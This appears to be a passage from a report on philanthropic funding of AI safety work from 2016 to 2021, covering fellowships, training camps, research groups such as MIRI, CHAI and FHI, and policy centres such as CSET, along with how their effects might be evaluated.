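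Open Philanthropy's four classes of fellows up to 2021 cost $6.9 million, or about $237,000 per fellow. It accepted 29 people from more than 1,130 applications, fewer than 3%. It looked for applicants with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term impacts of AI a central focus of their research. Fellows could decide which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

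Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. One possible explanation is that computer science students were becoming interested in AI risk well before the public was. A simpler one is that machine learning was attracting more doctoral students and more of them had heard of a generous fellowship.

### The class of 2018

The first class has had the longest time to show results. The last column of this table lists the fellows' later work, which may not be their current work.

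| Fellow | In 2018 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | PhD student at Stanford, working on provably reliable machine learning | Professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| Chris Maddison | Doctoral student at Oxford and research scientist at DeepMind | Professor at Toronto |
| Felix Berkenkamp | PhD student at ETH Zurich, working on robots that learn safely | Researcher at Bosch's AI centre |
| Jon Gauthier | PhD student at MIT, working on computational models of language | Research on language in the brain |
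| Michael Janner | About to start a PhD at Berkeley | Research at Berkeley on reinforcement learning |
| Noam Brown | PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, creator of the poker program Libratus | Researcher at Meta, then OpenAI |
| Ruth Fong | Doctoral student at Oxford, working on the internal representations of neural networks | Teaching post at Princeton |

Every fellow continued in research or teaching, as one would expect of such a strong group. Two had already won best-paper awards at a leading machine learning conference, and Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* presents her award as an academic honour, one of seven worldwide.

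It is less clear how many of them the fellowship brought into AI risk work. Raghunathan, Berkenkamp and Fong had the research interests closest to technical AI safety, but they had them before Open Philanthropy chose them. The fellowship may have given them more freedom to pursue the work, or put them in touch with people who thought about catastrophe, but a list of jobs can't show either. Brown's move to OpenAI is also hard to judge, since a donor worried about AI could see a job at a leading AI company as influence over safety or as help in building more powerful systems.

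Open Philanthropy still funds this kind of support. Berger and Oehlsen call the shortage of trained people a severe bottleneck and list fellowships leading to nonprofits, government offices and AI companies among the programs it funds.

### Workshops and placements

MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) jointly ran the best-known short programmes. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program lasted two to three weeks and was aimed at people with a strong background in mathematics or computer science. AI Risk for Computer Scientists was a workshop lasting a few days. Both also helped MIRI find possible recruits, so a participant who later joined MIRI may have been someone it was already considering.

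Open Philanthropy held its own workshop, where grantees and potential grantees gave talks on making AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend. Dewey thought the academics took to the subject quickly and looked for ideas close to their existing work. He also favoured workshops at machine learning conferences, because that field publishes mainly through conferences rather than journals.

Placements put a newcomer inside a research group for longer. CHAI's interns spent several months at Berkeley on a project with a mentor. FHI's Research Scholars Programme offered two-year salaried posts to people early in their research careers. A placement is a better test of whether someone can do the work than a week of talks, and the host learns a lot about a possible employee. But a two-year post is itself a research job, so counting its current holders as successes would make the programme look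 effective by definition. None of the evaluations described below covers either scheme separately.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp was much cheaper and far less selective than the fellowship. Linda Linsefors, a physicist who wanted collaborators in AI safety, proposed the camp to people she met at a conference in London in November 2017. The first camp took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018. Thirty-two people applied, the organizers accepted 25, and 21 came.

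The participants formed five teams around research topics they had proposed themselves. They prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. There were no teachers, and senior researchers were often slow to answer requests for advice. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting the organizers' unpaid time and some expenses they paid themselves.

The organizers reported results a month later. One team had received funding to continue, and another was writing a paper. At least two participants, about 10% of those who attended, had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more felt more motivated or more confident about research. The organizers acknowledged that many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came. The share whose careers change could be higher than 10%, since confidence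 can keep someone in a field, or lower, since plans made at the end of an intense ten days may not last.

A second camp followed near Prague in October 2018, and 21 participants filled in a feedback form. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the camp 4.76 on average and their likelihood of recommending it 4.71. The preparation phase averaged only 3.33 and the way topics were generated 3.19. The published results omit the number of attendees, so the response rate is unknown. The feedback was useful for improving the next camp and included specific complaints about flies, hot bedrooms and a teammate who contributed little. The form had no question about what participants would have done otherwise, and high ratings do not show that the camp changed their careers.

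In *Funding case: AI Safety Camp*, the organizers Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors reported that the camp had run eight editions over five years, with 251 participants in 74 teams, and had moved online. They estimated that a full edition for about 160 people would cost $313,000, or nearly $2,000 each, mostly for stipends, and that a minimal edition without stipends would cost $58,000. A later appeal, Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, sought $40,000 to run 25 projects.

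The fellowship cost more than a hundred times as much per participant as the full camp, but the cost per hour of work was similar. A fellow working 1,800 hours a year for five years costs about $26 an hour, and a camp participant who puts in about 100 hours costs about $20 an hour. The fellowship paid a few people for years of research, while the camp let many people try the work before committing to it.

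The strongest evidence for the camp comes from individual alumni. One employee of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote that the sixth camp got him into the field and that he knew of no other formal programme that could have replaced it. Ellen then went through LinkedIn profiles and found six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders. This is decent evidence that the camp sometimes mattered a great deal, but little evidence of its effect on the average participant, because people whose careers it did not affect have less reason to write in. Ellen and Linsefors also cite a survey by the AI researcher Daniel Filan in which the camp ranked first for average usefulness. They commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to survey and interview alumni more carefully.

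The camp ran for years without a grant from Open Philanthropy. Ellen said it mostly had not applied because it did not fit the grant programmes, as it was not attached to a university and did not select heavily for "highly promising young people". He had also heard that another training organization had to adopt research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, which he and Linsefors were not prepared to do. Another reason he gave was that he had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies. This is one applicant's account, partly second-hand, and Open Philanthropy might describe it differently.

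Only the smaller donors were left, and their judges overlapped here too. According to Ellen and Linsefors, the same person evaluated the camp for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund in the latest round, and was not very interested in most of its projects.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

The reading course AGI Safety Fundamentals started at the end of the period. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything a human can.) Before it, newcomers mostly relied on informal reading groups, whose quality depended on their members. The AI researcher Richard Ngo put together a fixed curriculum, and between January and March 2021 ten leaders of local groups tried it in two cohorts of five. Each cohort met for seven weeks with an experienced researcher. The leaders could then teach later cohorts, so the course could grow without using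 much more of the researchers' time.

Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. One organizer expected about 50 and received 268.

The organizers later traced a class of 342 people. It must have started after the second round, which had fewer applicants than that. They judged from application forms that 18 (5%) were working on AI safety at admission. In January 2024 they sent out a survey and searched for each person's online profiles and publications, and found 123 (36%) working on AI safety roughly full-time.

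This is the most complete follow-up of any programme described here, because it covers people who did not answer the survey. But a good part of the increase of 31 percentage points would probably have happened without the course, because people apply to a course on AI safety when they are already thinking of working on it, and the number of jobs in the field grew quickly during 2023.

### The 2020 survey

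Open Philanthropy instead asked people already in the field what had brought them there. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* presents the results of the survey, which ran from September to November 2020. It covered longtermist work in general, so some respondents worked on pandemics or on building the effective altruism movement rather than on AI.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited 242 people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and 217 (90%) replied. That is a very high rate for a questionnaire that typically took about three hours, even with a $200 payment. The answers therefore represent the invited group well, but that group was hand-picked, and some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

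Respondents rated how much 34 organizations, pieces of writing, and groups or forums had helped or hindered them. Organizations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. On a separate question that allowed people to name individuals, the split was different:

| Source of influence | Approximate share of credit |
|---|---|
| Organizations | 40% |
| Conversations and other contact with specific people | 30% |
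| Books, articles and other writings | 15% |
| Groups and discussion forums | 10% |

The items that did well on every measure were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's conferences), local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. OpenAI, CFAR and the forum LessWrong did slightly less well. Student groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received about half of the credit given to local groups.

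The training programmes are hard to isolate in these results. For instance, when someone named a workshop that MIRI and CFAR ran together, Rose split the credit equally between the two organizations. The results suggest that formal training was only one route among many. When respondents could name anything in their lives that had increased their expected impact, about half of their answers had no clear connection to effective altruism. Some named a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

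The survey also could not cover most of the programmes' later work. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015–2018, partly because newcomers take a few years to become known to the advisers. The first fellows had only just begun in 2018, and the reading course did not exist yet.

Rose describes the survey as "primarily data about success stories". Someone who attended a workshop, disliked it and went into banking would not have been invited to respond. The survey would also miss people whom the movement's culture put off altogether. Respondents had a reason to be polite, because Open Philanthropy could see who they were and funded many of the organizations they were rating. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own score.

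### The selection problem

Neither credit in a survey nor posts on LinkedIn show what participants would have done without the programme. Programmes look for talented people who already care about AI risk, and these people are the most likely to enter the field on their own.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the field two years later | 40 | 40 |
| Would have been working in it anyway | 35 | 5 |
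| Added by the programme | 5 | 35 |
| Cost per added person | $42,000 | $6,000 |

Both programmes can accurately report a placement rate of 40%, but Programme A raised participants' chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points and Programme B raised it by 35. Programme A paid seven times as much for each additional person who entered the field.

A donor who rewards high placement rates may even make matters worse, because the easiest way to raise the rate is to admit people who are already on their way into the field and need the programme least. The Open Phil AI Fellowship was probably closer to Programme A, since its selection criteria included an interest in the long-term impacts of AI. The reading course admitted more beginners and, despite its lower cost, could have had a larger effect on whether people entered the field.

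A programme may also help people who would have joined the field anyway. They might join a year earlier, choose a better problem or find collaborators. A fellowship might also keep a doctoral student from moving to another subject when a professor's grant ends. The 5 points would not include these gains, so a small effect on entry does not mean that a programme was a waste of money.

### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

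Rejected applicants give some idea of what participants would have done otherwise, because they also wanted to take part. Suppose Programme A rejected 200 people, and 30 of them (15%) were working in the field two years later. Subtracting this 15% from the participants' 40% gives an estimated effect of 25 points, which is more cautious than crediting the programme with all 40 placements. In this example, the estimate is still five times the true effect, because the programme admitted the applicants who were most likely to succeed.

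Comparing people near the cut-off reduces that problem, because those just above and just below it were probably quite similar to begin with. If 6 of the 20 lowest-ranked participants entered the field and 4 of the 20 highest-ranked rejected applicants did, the gap would be 10 percentage points, but two people would account for all of it. The 95% confidence interval would run from about minus 17 to plus 37 points, so the programme could have been harmful or excellent. Evaluators would have to combine several years of applicants to learn much, and even then the result would only apply to borderline cases.

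Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would be better still, since only chance would then separate those admitted from those rejected. But some of those rejected would join another programme, and the comparison would then measure the advantage of one programme over the next best. Others might take rejection as a sign that they should give up, which would make the programme look more effective than it was.

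None of the evaluations described here made these comparisons. Open Philanthropy could have tried, since it had received more than 1,100 applications to the fellowship by 2021. Most of the applicants it rejected were presumably current or incoming doctoral students, and their later papers would be public. The organizers of the reading course could also have looked up the people they turned down, as they did with their 342 participants.

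## Histories of the research groups

Someone who finished one of these programmes and wanted to do technical research outside a company had few places to apply. For most of 2016–2021 the main ones were MIRI, an independent charity, and CHAI and FHI, which belonged to universities. A few new nonprofits joined them towards the end of the period and had large donors almost from the start. The groups supplied most of the 2018–2021 spending and reserve figures below so that donors could compare one group with another. The figures are rounded and unaudited.

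### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2015 MIRI took in $1.6 million, mostly from individuals, and spent $1.65 million. Nate Soares, its director, told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would spend no extra time on fundraising. Open Philanthropy then investigated whether MIRI's research justified that much funding.

In its main research programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI studied how an ideal reasoning machine would work. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, a machine could in principle calculate a very distant digit of pi, but until it does, it should probably assign a 10% chance to that digit being 7. Another problem was how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

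Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add. MIRI sent five. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the first four. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme, and everyone except the outside academics then met for a day to compare impressions.

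Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The systems that brought public attention back in 2023 came from deep learning, which supports their doubt.

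The verdict on quality is harder to interpret. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress, so their reaction is weak evidence either way. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic, but he had collaborated with MIRI. The outside academics were more independent, but Open Philanthropy wanted their help mainly in judging how much progress MIRI had made, and relied on its own circle to judge whether the research mattered.

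Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's planned spending, partly because of the attitude this amount would signal. It thought its doubts might be wrong and that traditional funders were unlikely to support such unusual research. It also wanted to recognize MIRI for writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was.

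MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant and its second-largest single contribution. The largest contribution was presumably the gift of about $525,000 in 2013. The grant followed a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson. MIRI still planned its growth on the assumption that its other donors would keep giving.

### MIRI's growth and its secret research

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced the next grant, $3.75 million over three years, which was two and a half times as much per year as the previous one. It also explained that a large grant in 2016 might have looked like a stronger endorsement than the funder intended, because the funder had made few grants in the field by then. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an additional $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019.

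Spread evenly, the two grants provided about $2.6 million a year from early 2019, slightly more than half of the $4.8 million that MIRI planned to spend that year. The remaining $2.2 million is close to MIRI's whole budget in 2016, so MIRI would probably have survived at its old size without Open Philanthropy, whose money mostly paid for growth. This assumes that other donors would have given the same amount without the grants. Some might have given more to fill the gap, and others might have taken a refusal by Open Philanthropy as a warning and given less.

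Much of the growth went into research that failed. MIRI began new projects in 2017 and hired engineers for them. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most results secret by default, because publishing them might help others build dangerous AI, and it published almost nothing that year. In December 2020 it said the new projects had been disappointing and that it was ending them, and most of the engineers left.

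MIRI's secrecy may have been prudent, but it left donors with little evidence to judge the work by, and only MIRI could say when the work had stopped being promising. Some of its theoretical work remained public, such as a 2018 series on machines that are part of the world they reason about, and a 2021 method by Scott Garrabrant for inferring the order of events from data.

In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency and Vitalik Buterin gave about $4 million. Together these gifts were nearly three times what Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI by February 2019. They came just after MIRI had admitted its largest failure, so the donors evidently used different standards from the 2016 review.

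One measure of a group's security is how many months its reserves would cover its planned spending if all new income stopped. In 2016 MIRI had $2.4–2.6 million in reserve, enough for 14 to 16 months at its budget of about $2 million a year. At the end of 2018 it had enough for about 18 months. At the end of 2021 it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for 60 months at its planned spending of $6 million a year.

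In 2016, MIRI could have run out of money within a year and a half if its donors had lost interest. By the end of 2021, it could have kept going until the end of 2026 without raising more money, as long as its donors honoured their pledges. This protected MIRI well against a change in donors' tastes, but it also meant that donors could do little to make MIRI change course if its work was going badly.

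The standing of MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the main advantage MIRI had in 2022–2023 that a new group could not have built. He had been writing about AI catastrophe for two decades, and in March 2023 *Time* published his call for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He might have kept writing without a salaried research staff, so his standing is weak evidence for the value of MIRI's growth. MIRI's research methods probably mattered less to the later field. Gavin Leech, introducing a later survey of safety research, wrote that in five years "the live agendas have changed completely".

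### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI had an easier start than MIRI because Stuart Russell was already a prominent professor at Berkeley. CHAI's first grant from Open Philanthropy was more than ten times as large as the one MIRI received the same month.

CHAI reported spending surprisingly little: $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept it well below its plan. Its second Open Philanthropy grant, spread evenly over its term, would have provided more than $2 million for 2021, well above what CHAI spent from all sources. At the end of 2021, CHAI still had about $11 million in cash and pledges, almost as much as the whole grant it had received that January.

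CHAI's best-known research was on inverse reinforcement learning. Programmers normally write down a goal for the system to pursue, but in this approach the system infers what people want from what they do. A 2021 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell shows why a written goal can be dangerous. If a person cares about ten things and the machine's goal covers only six, a machine with limited resources will sacrifice the other four to get more of the six. CHAI also ran a competition in the video game *Minecraft*, with tasks that are easy for people to judge but hard to define, such as building a nice-looking waterfall.

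By 2022 companies were using a related method, training on human ratings of a system's answers, to make chatbots more helpful. CHAI deserves only a small part of the credit, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had done much of the work on that method.

People are easier to trace. While at CHAI, Rohin Shah started a weekly newsletter on technical safety research in 2018, and by 2021 he was continuing it with colleagues at DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley doctoral student who published with professors close to CHAI, went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction. Russell signed FLI's pause letter and testified to the US Senate in July 2023. A new centre could not quickly have recruited a scientist of his reputation, but he would have had that reputation and his professorship without the grants. The grants' effect is more likely to show in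 the students who chose this subject over another branch of machine learning.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project. Its early money came mainly from the Oxford Martin School, which the author James Martin had funded to study the problems of the century. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by one of its longest-serving researchers, gives these main sources of income:

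| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| FLI, from Musk's gift | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2 million | About 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

The 2018 award to FHI was more than three times as large as the first three sources combined. It was worth about $17 million at the exchange rate of the time, which would make it one of Open Philanthropy's four largest awards of the period to groups doing AI risk work. A large part of the money was never spent. The earlier total for six large AI awards does not include this one, and it is unclear how much of it should count as AI funding, because FHI also worked on other subjects.

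FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. It produced the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 to become an independent organization and escape the university's bureaucracy.

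FHI hired researchers on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. He considered this a strength because it let FHI take a chance on unusual people. The turnover also meant that FHI preserved the field mostly by training people who then worked elsewhere. Jan Leike, for example, worked on technical safety at FHI in 2016 and was at OpenAI by 2021.

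### Why the institute closed

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the Faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. Its lead researchers and many of its junior staff gradually left, and in late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of those who remained. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" for this. He describes a small grant that both the donor and the university had approved, but which took 308 emails to reach an account FHI could use. A lack of money was not the cause. FHI still had unspent funds from the 2018 grant, and at the end of 2021 it reportedly had enough to last until it expected to be able to raise money again.

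He also criticizes FHI for putting too little effort into its relationship with the Faculty, misjudging how other parts of the university would take its messages, and keeping an informal structure it had outgrown.

Sandberg's report is an insider's account of FHI's closure. He calls it neither unbiased nor complete, and it does not include the Faculty's reasons. The philosophy news site Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also attributes the closure to the Faculty's decisions, but it relies on FHI's statement and Sandberg's report, so it adds little independent support. The sequence of events is reasonably clear, but who was more at fault remains an open question.

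Money may still have contributed indirectly. Sandberg writes that the 2018 grant came from the largest donation in the Faculty's history and that the Faculty had limited administrative capacity to hire. A sudden large award to a group inside a small department probably worsened a conflict that slower growth might have avoided. Open Philanthropy could not have solved the problem by giving more money, because FHI was not allowed to accept it. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is more valuable than a large amount of funding.

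### New nonprofits

Andreas Stuhlmüller started Ought in San Francisco in 2018. It tested whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions and giving each to someone who saw only that question. If this worked, people might be able to check the reasoning of a system too capable to check directly. At the end of 2018 Ought had about six months of reserves and was waiting to hear whether Open Philanthropy would renew its grant. By 2021 it was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company.

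Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) both started in Berkeley in 2021. Redwood's first project tried to make a language model continue stories without any violence, as practice for enforcing more important rules, such as a ban on deceiving people. ARC worked on getting a model to report what it knows, not just what a human would believe. Neither group was looking for donations from the public at the end of 2021, and Redwood had said that more money would not increase its output by much.

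Some groups were much more secure than others at that point. The table uses the same calculation as for MIRI and adds AI Impacts, which had only one or two staff for most of 2021.

| Group | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Months of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1.25 million | $1.75 million | $11 million | 75 |
| MIRI | About $7.5 million | $6 million | $30 million | 60 |
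| Ought | $1.4 million | $2 million | $3.8 million | 23 |
| AI Impacts | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 6 |

AI Impacts was the least secure of the four groups and spent less in all of 2021 than MIRI spent in two weeks. Its founder, Katja Grace, had worked with FHI researchers on a survey, published in 2017, that asked AI experts when machines would match humans and how likely an extremely bad outcome was. AI Impacts ran follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023, which found that experts expected human-level AI sooner than before. A new group could have asked the same questions, but it would have had to rely on the earlier survey to measure any change.

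ARC was only two years old when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but a team there had already tested the model for dangerous abilities. ARC could do this so soon because its founder, Christiano, had worked on safety at OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy since at least 2016. Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder of Redwood, had previously worked at MIRI. In these cases, people's experience mattered more than the organization's age, which makes it harder to argue that donors had to keep any particular group running.

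### What other funders might have paid for

FHI's early history gives the best idea of what would have happened without these donors, because FHI had to rely on other money for about ten years. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Later, Amlin paid it to study how insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models might endanger the whole industry. Sandberg calls that work useful but not a natural fit. He writes that the early FHI sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay its bills, and had to write papers that ordinary academics would recognize.

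This suggests that other funders would have funded some of the same people to work on different subjects. FHI produced *Superintelligence* under these conditions, so such funding did not rule out work on AI catastrophe, but it would probably have supported far fewer than 40 people.

Without philanthropic grants, CHAI could have done more of its work on ordinary research grants than the other groups, since learning goals from human behaviour is a respectable problem in machine learning. Russell's students might have worked more on robots and less on catastrophic risk, however. MIRI had almost no chance of ordinary research grants and would have depended on its individual donors. Ought might have found investors earlier by building a product sooner and giving up its experiments with people. ARC's early theoretical work produced nothing to sell and fell outside any academic field that could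 judge it, so Christiano would most likely have had to do it inside an AI company or a university.

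## Histories of the policy organizations

Policy work at first grew more slowly than technical research. In his 2017 review for AI Impacts, Farquhar estimated that budgets for AI strategy rose by about 20% in 2016, while the field's total spending doubled. FHI ran the only large strategy centre, and a team at Yale studied the global politics of AI for little or no pay. Farquhar thought strategy work grew slowly probably because the field had no clear path for training strategy and policy researchers. He suggested a master's or doctoral course, and warned that policymakers might otherwise lack guidance on long-run strategy.

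In 2020 Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for the sake of AI governance. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance programme, guessed that 22 of them had gone almost entirely to governance work. Of those 22, four date from 2016 and 2017 combined and 14 from 2020.

### Why Open Philanthropy funded advice before proposals

Muehlhauser published the list in a post that opens with a success from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it and presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Carter went on to help draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid former Soviet states to decommission their weapons. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated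 more than 7,600 warheads.

Carter's group had a specific proposal for the senators, but Open Philanthropy had very few specific proposals. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics more cooperative by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave less time for safety work. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

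He illustrated its cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million each:

| | Grant without sign uncertainty | Grant with sign uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large benefit (+100 units) | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a large harm (−100 units) | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost per unit of benefit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Hits-based giving works much better when the failures are harmless. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value is only half that of the first.

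Muehlhauser therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might work on AI governance, and better advice for governments and companies. He also backed a few goals he thought were probably good, such as better methods for showing that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. A trained analyst can be useful whichever policy turns out to be right. But the staff of policy institutions publish and testify before that is known, so they take sides on some of the questions their funder could not answer.

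In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and that they agreed on very little, perhaps less than a few years earlier. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly concerned with humanity's long-run future, and that few of them had the skills for policy work. The vast majority of his programme's grantmaking had therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share that concern.

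### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The largest of these grants, $55 million from Open Philanthropy, launched Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy believed that security officials respected him and that he was unusually attentive to the dangers of new technologies. His first team included a former CIA China analyst, a former Pentagon cyber official and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

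Open Philanthropy's main argument for the grant was that national security officials often treat technological superiority as if it were the same as security, even though superiority does not prevent accidents and the race for it can push rivals towards striking first. Open Philanthropy hoped that well-informed advisers would make officials take these dangers seriously. It also recognized that useful advice might not be possible yet, and that drawing attention to AI might bring premature regulation. If Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its support.

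Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), left in spring 2021 for three White House posts in technology and national security. His departure could count as a success, since preparing people for policy jobs was one of CSET's goals. Dewey Murdick, CSET's head of data science, succeeded him as director, and that August Open Philanthropy awarded the centre another $38.9 million.

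CSET also had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million over two years from November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Spread evenly, that is $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

### How much of CSET's work concerned catastrophe

In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny described three streams of early work at CSET. One compared countries' positions in AI, using data on investment, publications and hardware. Another covered talent and knowledge, including trade and workforce policy and the theft of information. The third, the only one that came close to catastrophic risk, covered how AI would affect other strategic technologies and how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

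He also said that the main worry about current AI was its fragility rather than its power. He thought that someone with an undergraduate education in computer science could fool most systems, and that these systems were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber" than to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. This is weak evidence about his views on more advanced AI, because he was talking about the systems of 2019 and, as the head of a new Washington think tank, had good reason to avoid sounding like science fiction.

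*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) provides the best outside check on CSET. Sempere reviewed seven testimonies that he found connected with CSET, although one witness listed OpenAI as their employer and another listed an Oxford group. The testimonies covered cybersecurity, export controls, failures of AI systems, online radicalization, China's progress, scientific openness and American competitiveness. None of his summaries mentions extinction or humans losing control of AI, though two discuss the danger of relying on systems that haven't been properly tested. He found the testimonies thoughtful but could not tell whether they had changed any policy. Some of CSET's research also seemed positive to him, but it assumed that the United States was in an AI race with China.

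Sempere also noted that CSET did not look specifically for effective altruists when hiring, which helped it grow quickly. By its own account, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports by the time of its second large grant.

Work on catastrophe was probably a small part of this output, though the exact share depends on how one classifies borderline reports. For instance, a study of unreliable military AI is ordinary defence research, but it is also relevant to how an accidental war might start.

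### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a much narrower purpose. Open Philanthropy funded the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2018, and then funded GovAI within FHI in 2020. An essay on FHI's website argues that people worried about the long-run future should help build the field of AI governance. It also argues for preparing for more conventional developments, so even GovAI's subject extended beyond catastrophic risks.

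GovAI left FHI in 2021 to become independent. Open Philanthropy later granted it $2,537,600 over two years to do research and train newcomers. That is about $1.3 million a year, roughly a tenth of the annual funding from CSET's August 2021 grant. The money came through the Centre for Effective Altruism, so GovAI still relied on the effective altruism movement's donors after leaving Oxford.

GovAI's clearest early contribution to policy was its people. Toner studied China's AI industry from Beijing as a GovAI research affiliate before she joined CSET. The Oxford witness in Sempere's list, also from GovAI, told a US commission on China that the country was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. His testimony could have calmed fears of a race, but it may also have encouraged competition, because he recommended ways to keep the American lead.

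### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER, at Cambridge, works on threats to humanity in general, and there is little evidence about its policy work. Sempere skimmed its members' past research and sorted them by whether he thought their work mattered for the long-run future. He put about 5 researchers in the group he favoured, 4 in an uncertain group and 14 in a group he called "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this assessment "almost unfairly subjective", and it is a poor measure of research quality, since a good climate researcher could easily have landed in the last group.

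CSER contributed to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. In October 2019 it hosted a public lecture by Matheny on CSET's approach to AI and national security. The lecture is evidence that the two centres were in contact, but not that either influenced a government.

The British parliamentarians' group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors supported in 2021 had a more concrete result. It had ties to CSER and spent only about $40,000 in 2020, on one full-time employee. According to Sempere, it recruited 75 parliamentarians and persuaded the House of Lords to set up a one-year inquiry into how the country prepares for extreme risks. The group was clearer than most organizations in this field about the difference between access and results, writing that it had "not yet caused any actual changes to UK government policy".

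### The Center for a New American Security

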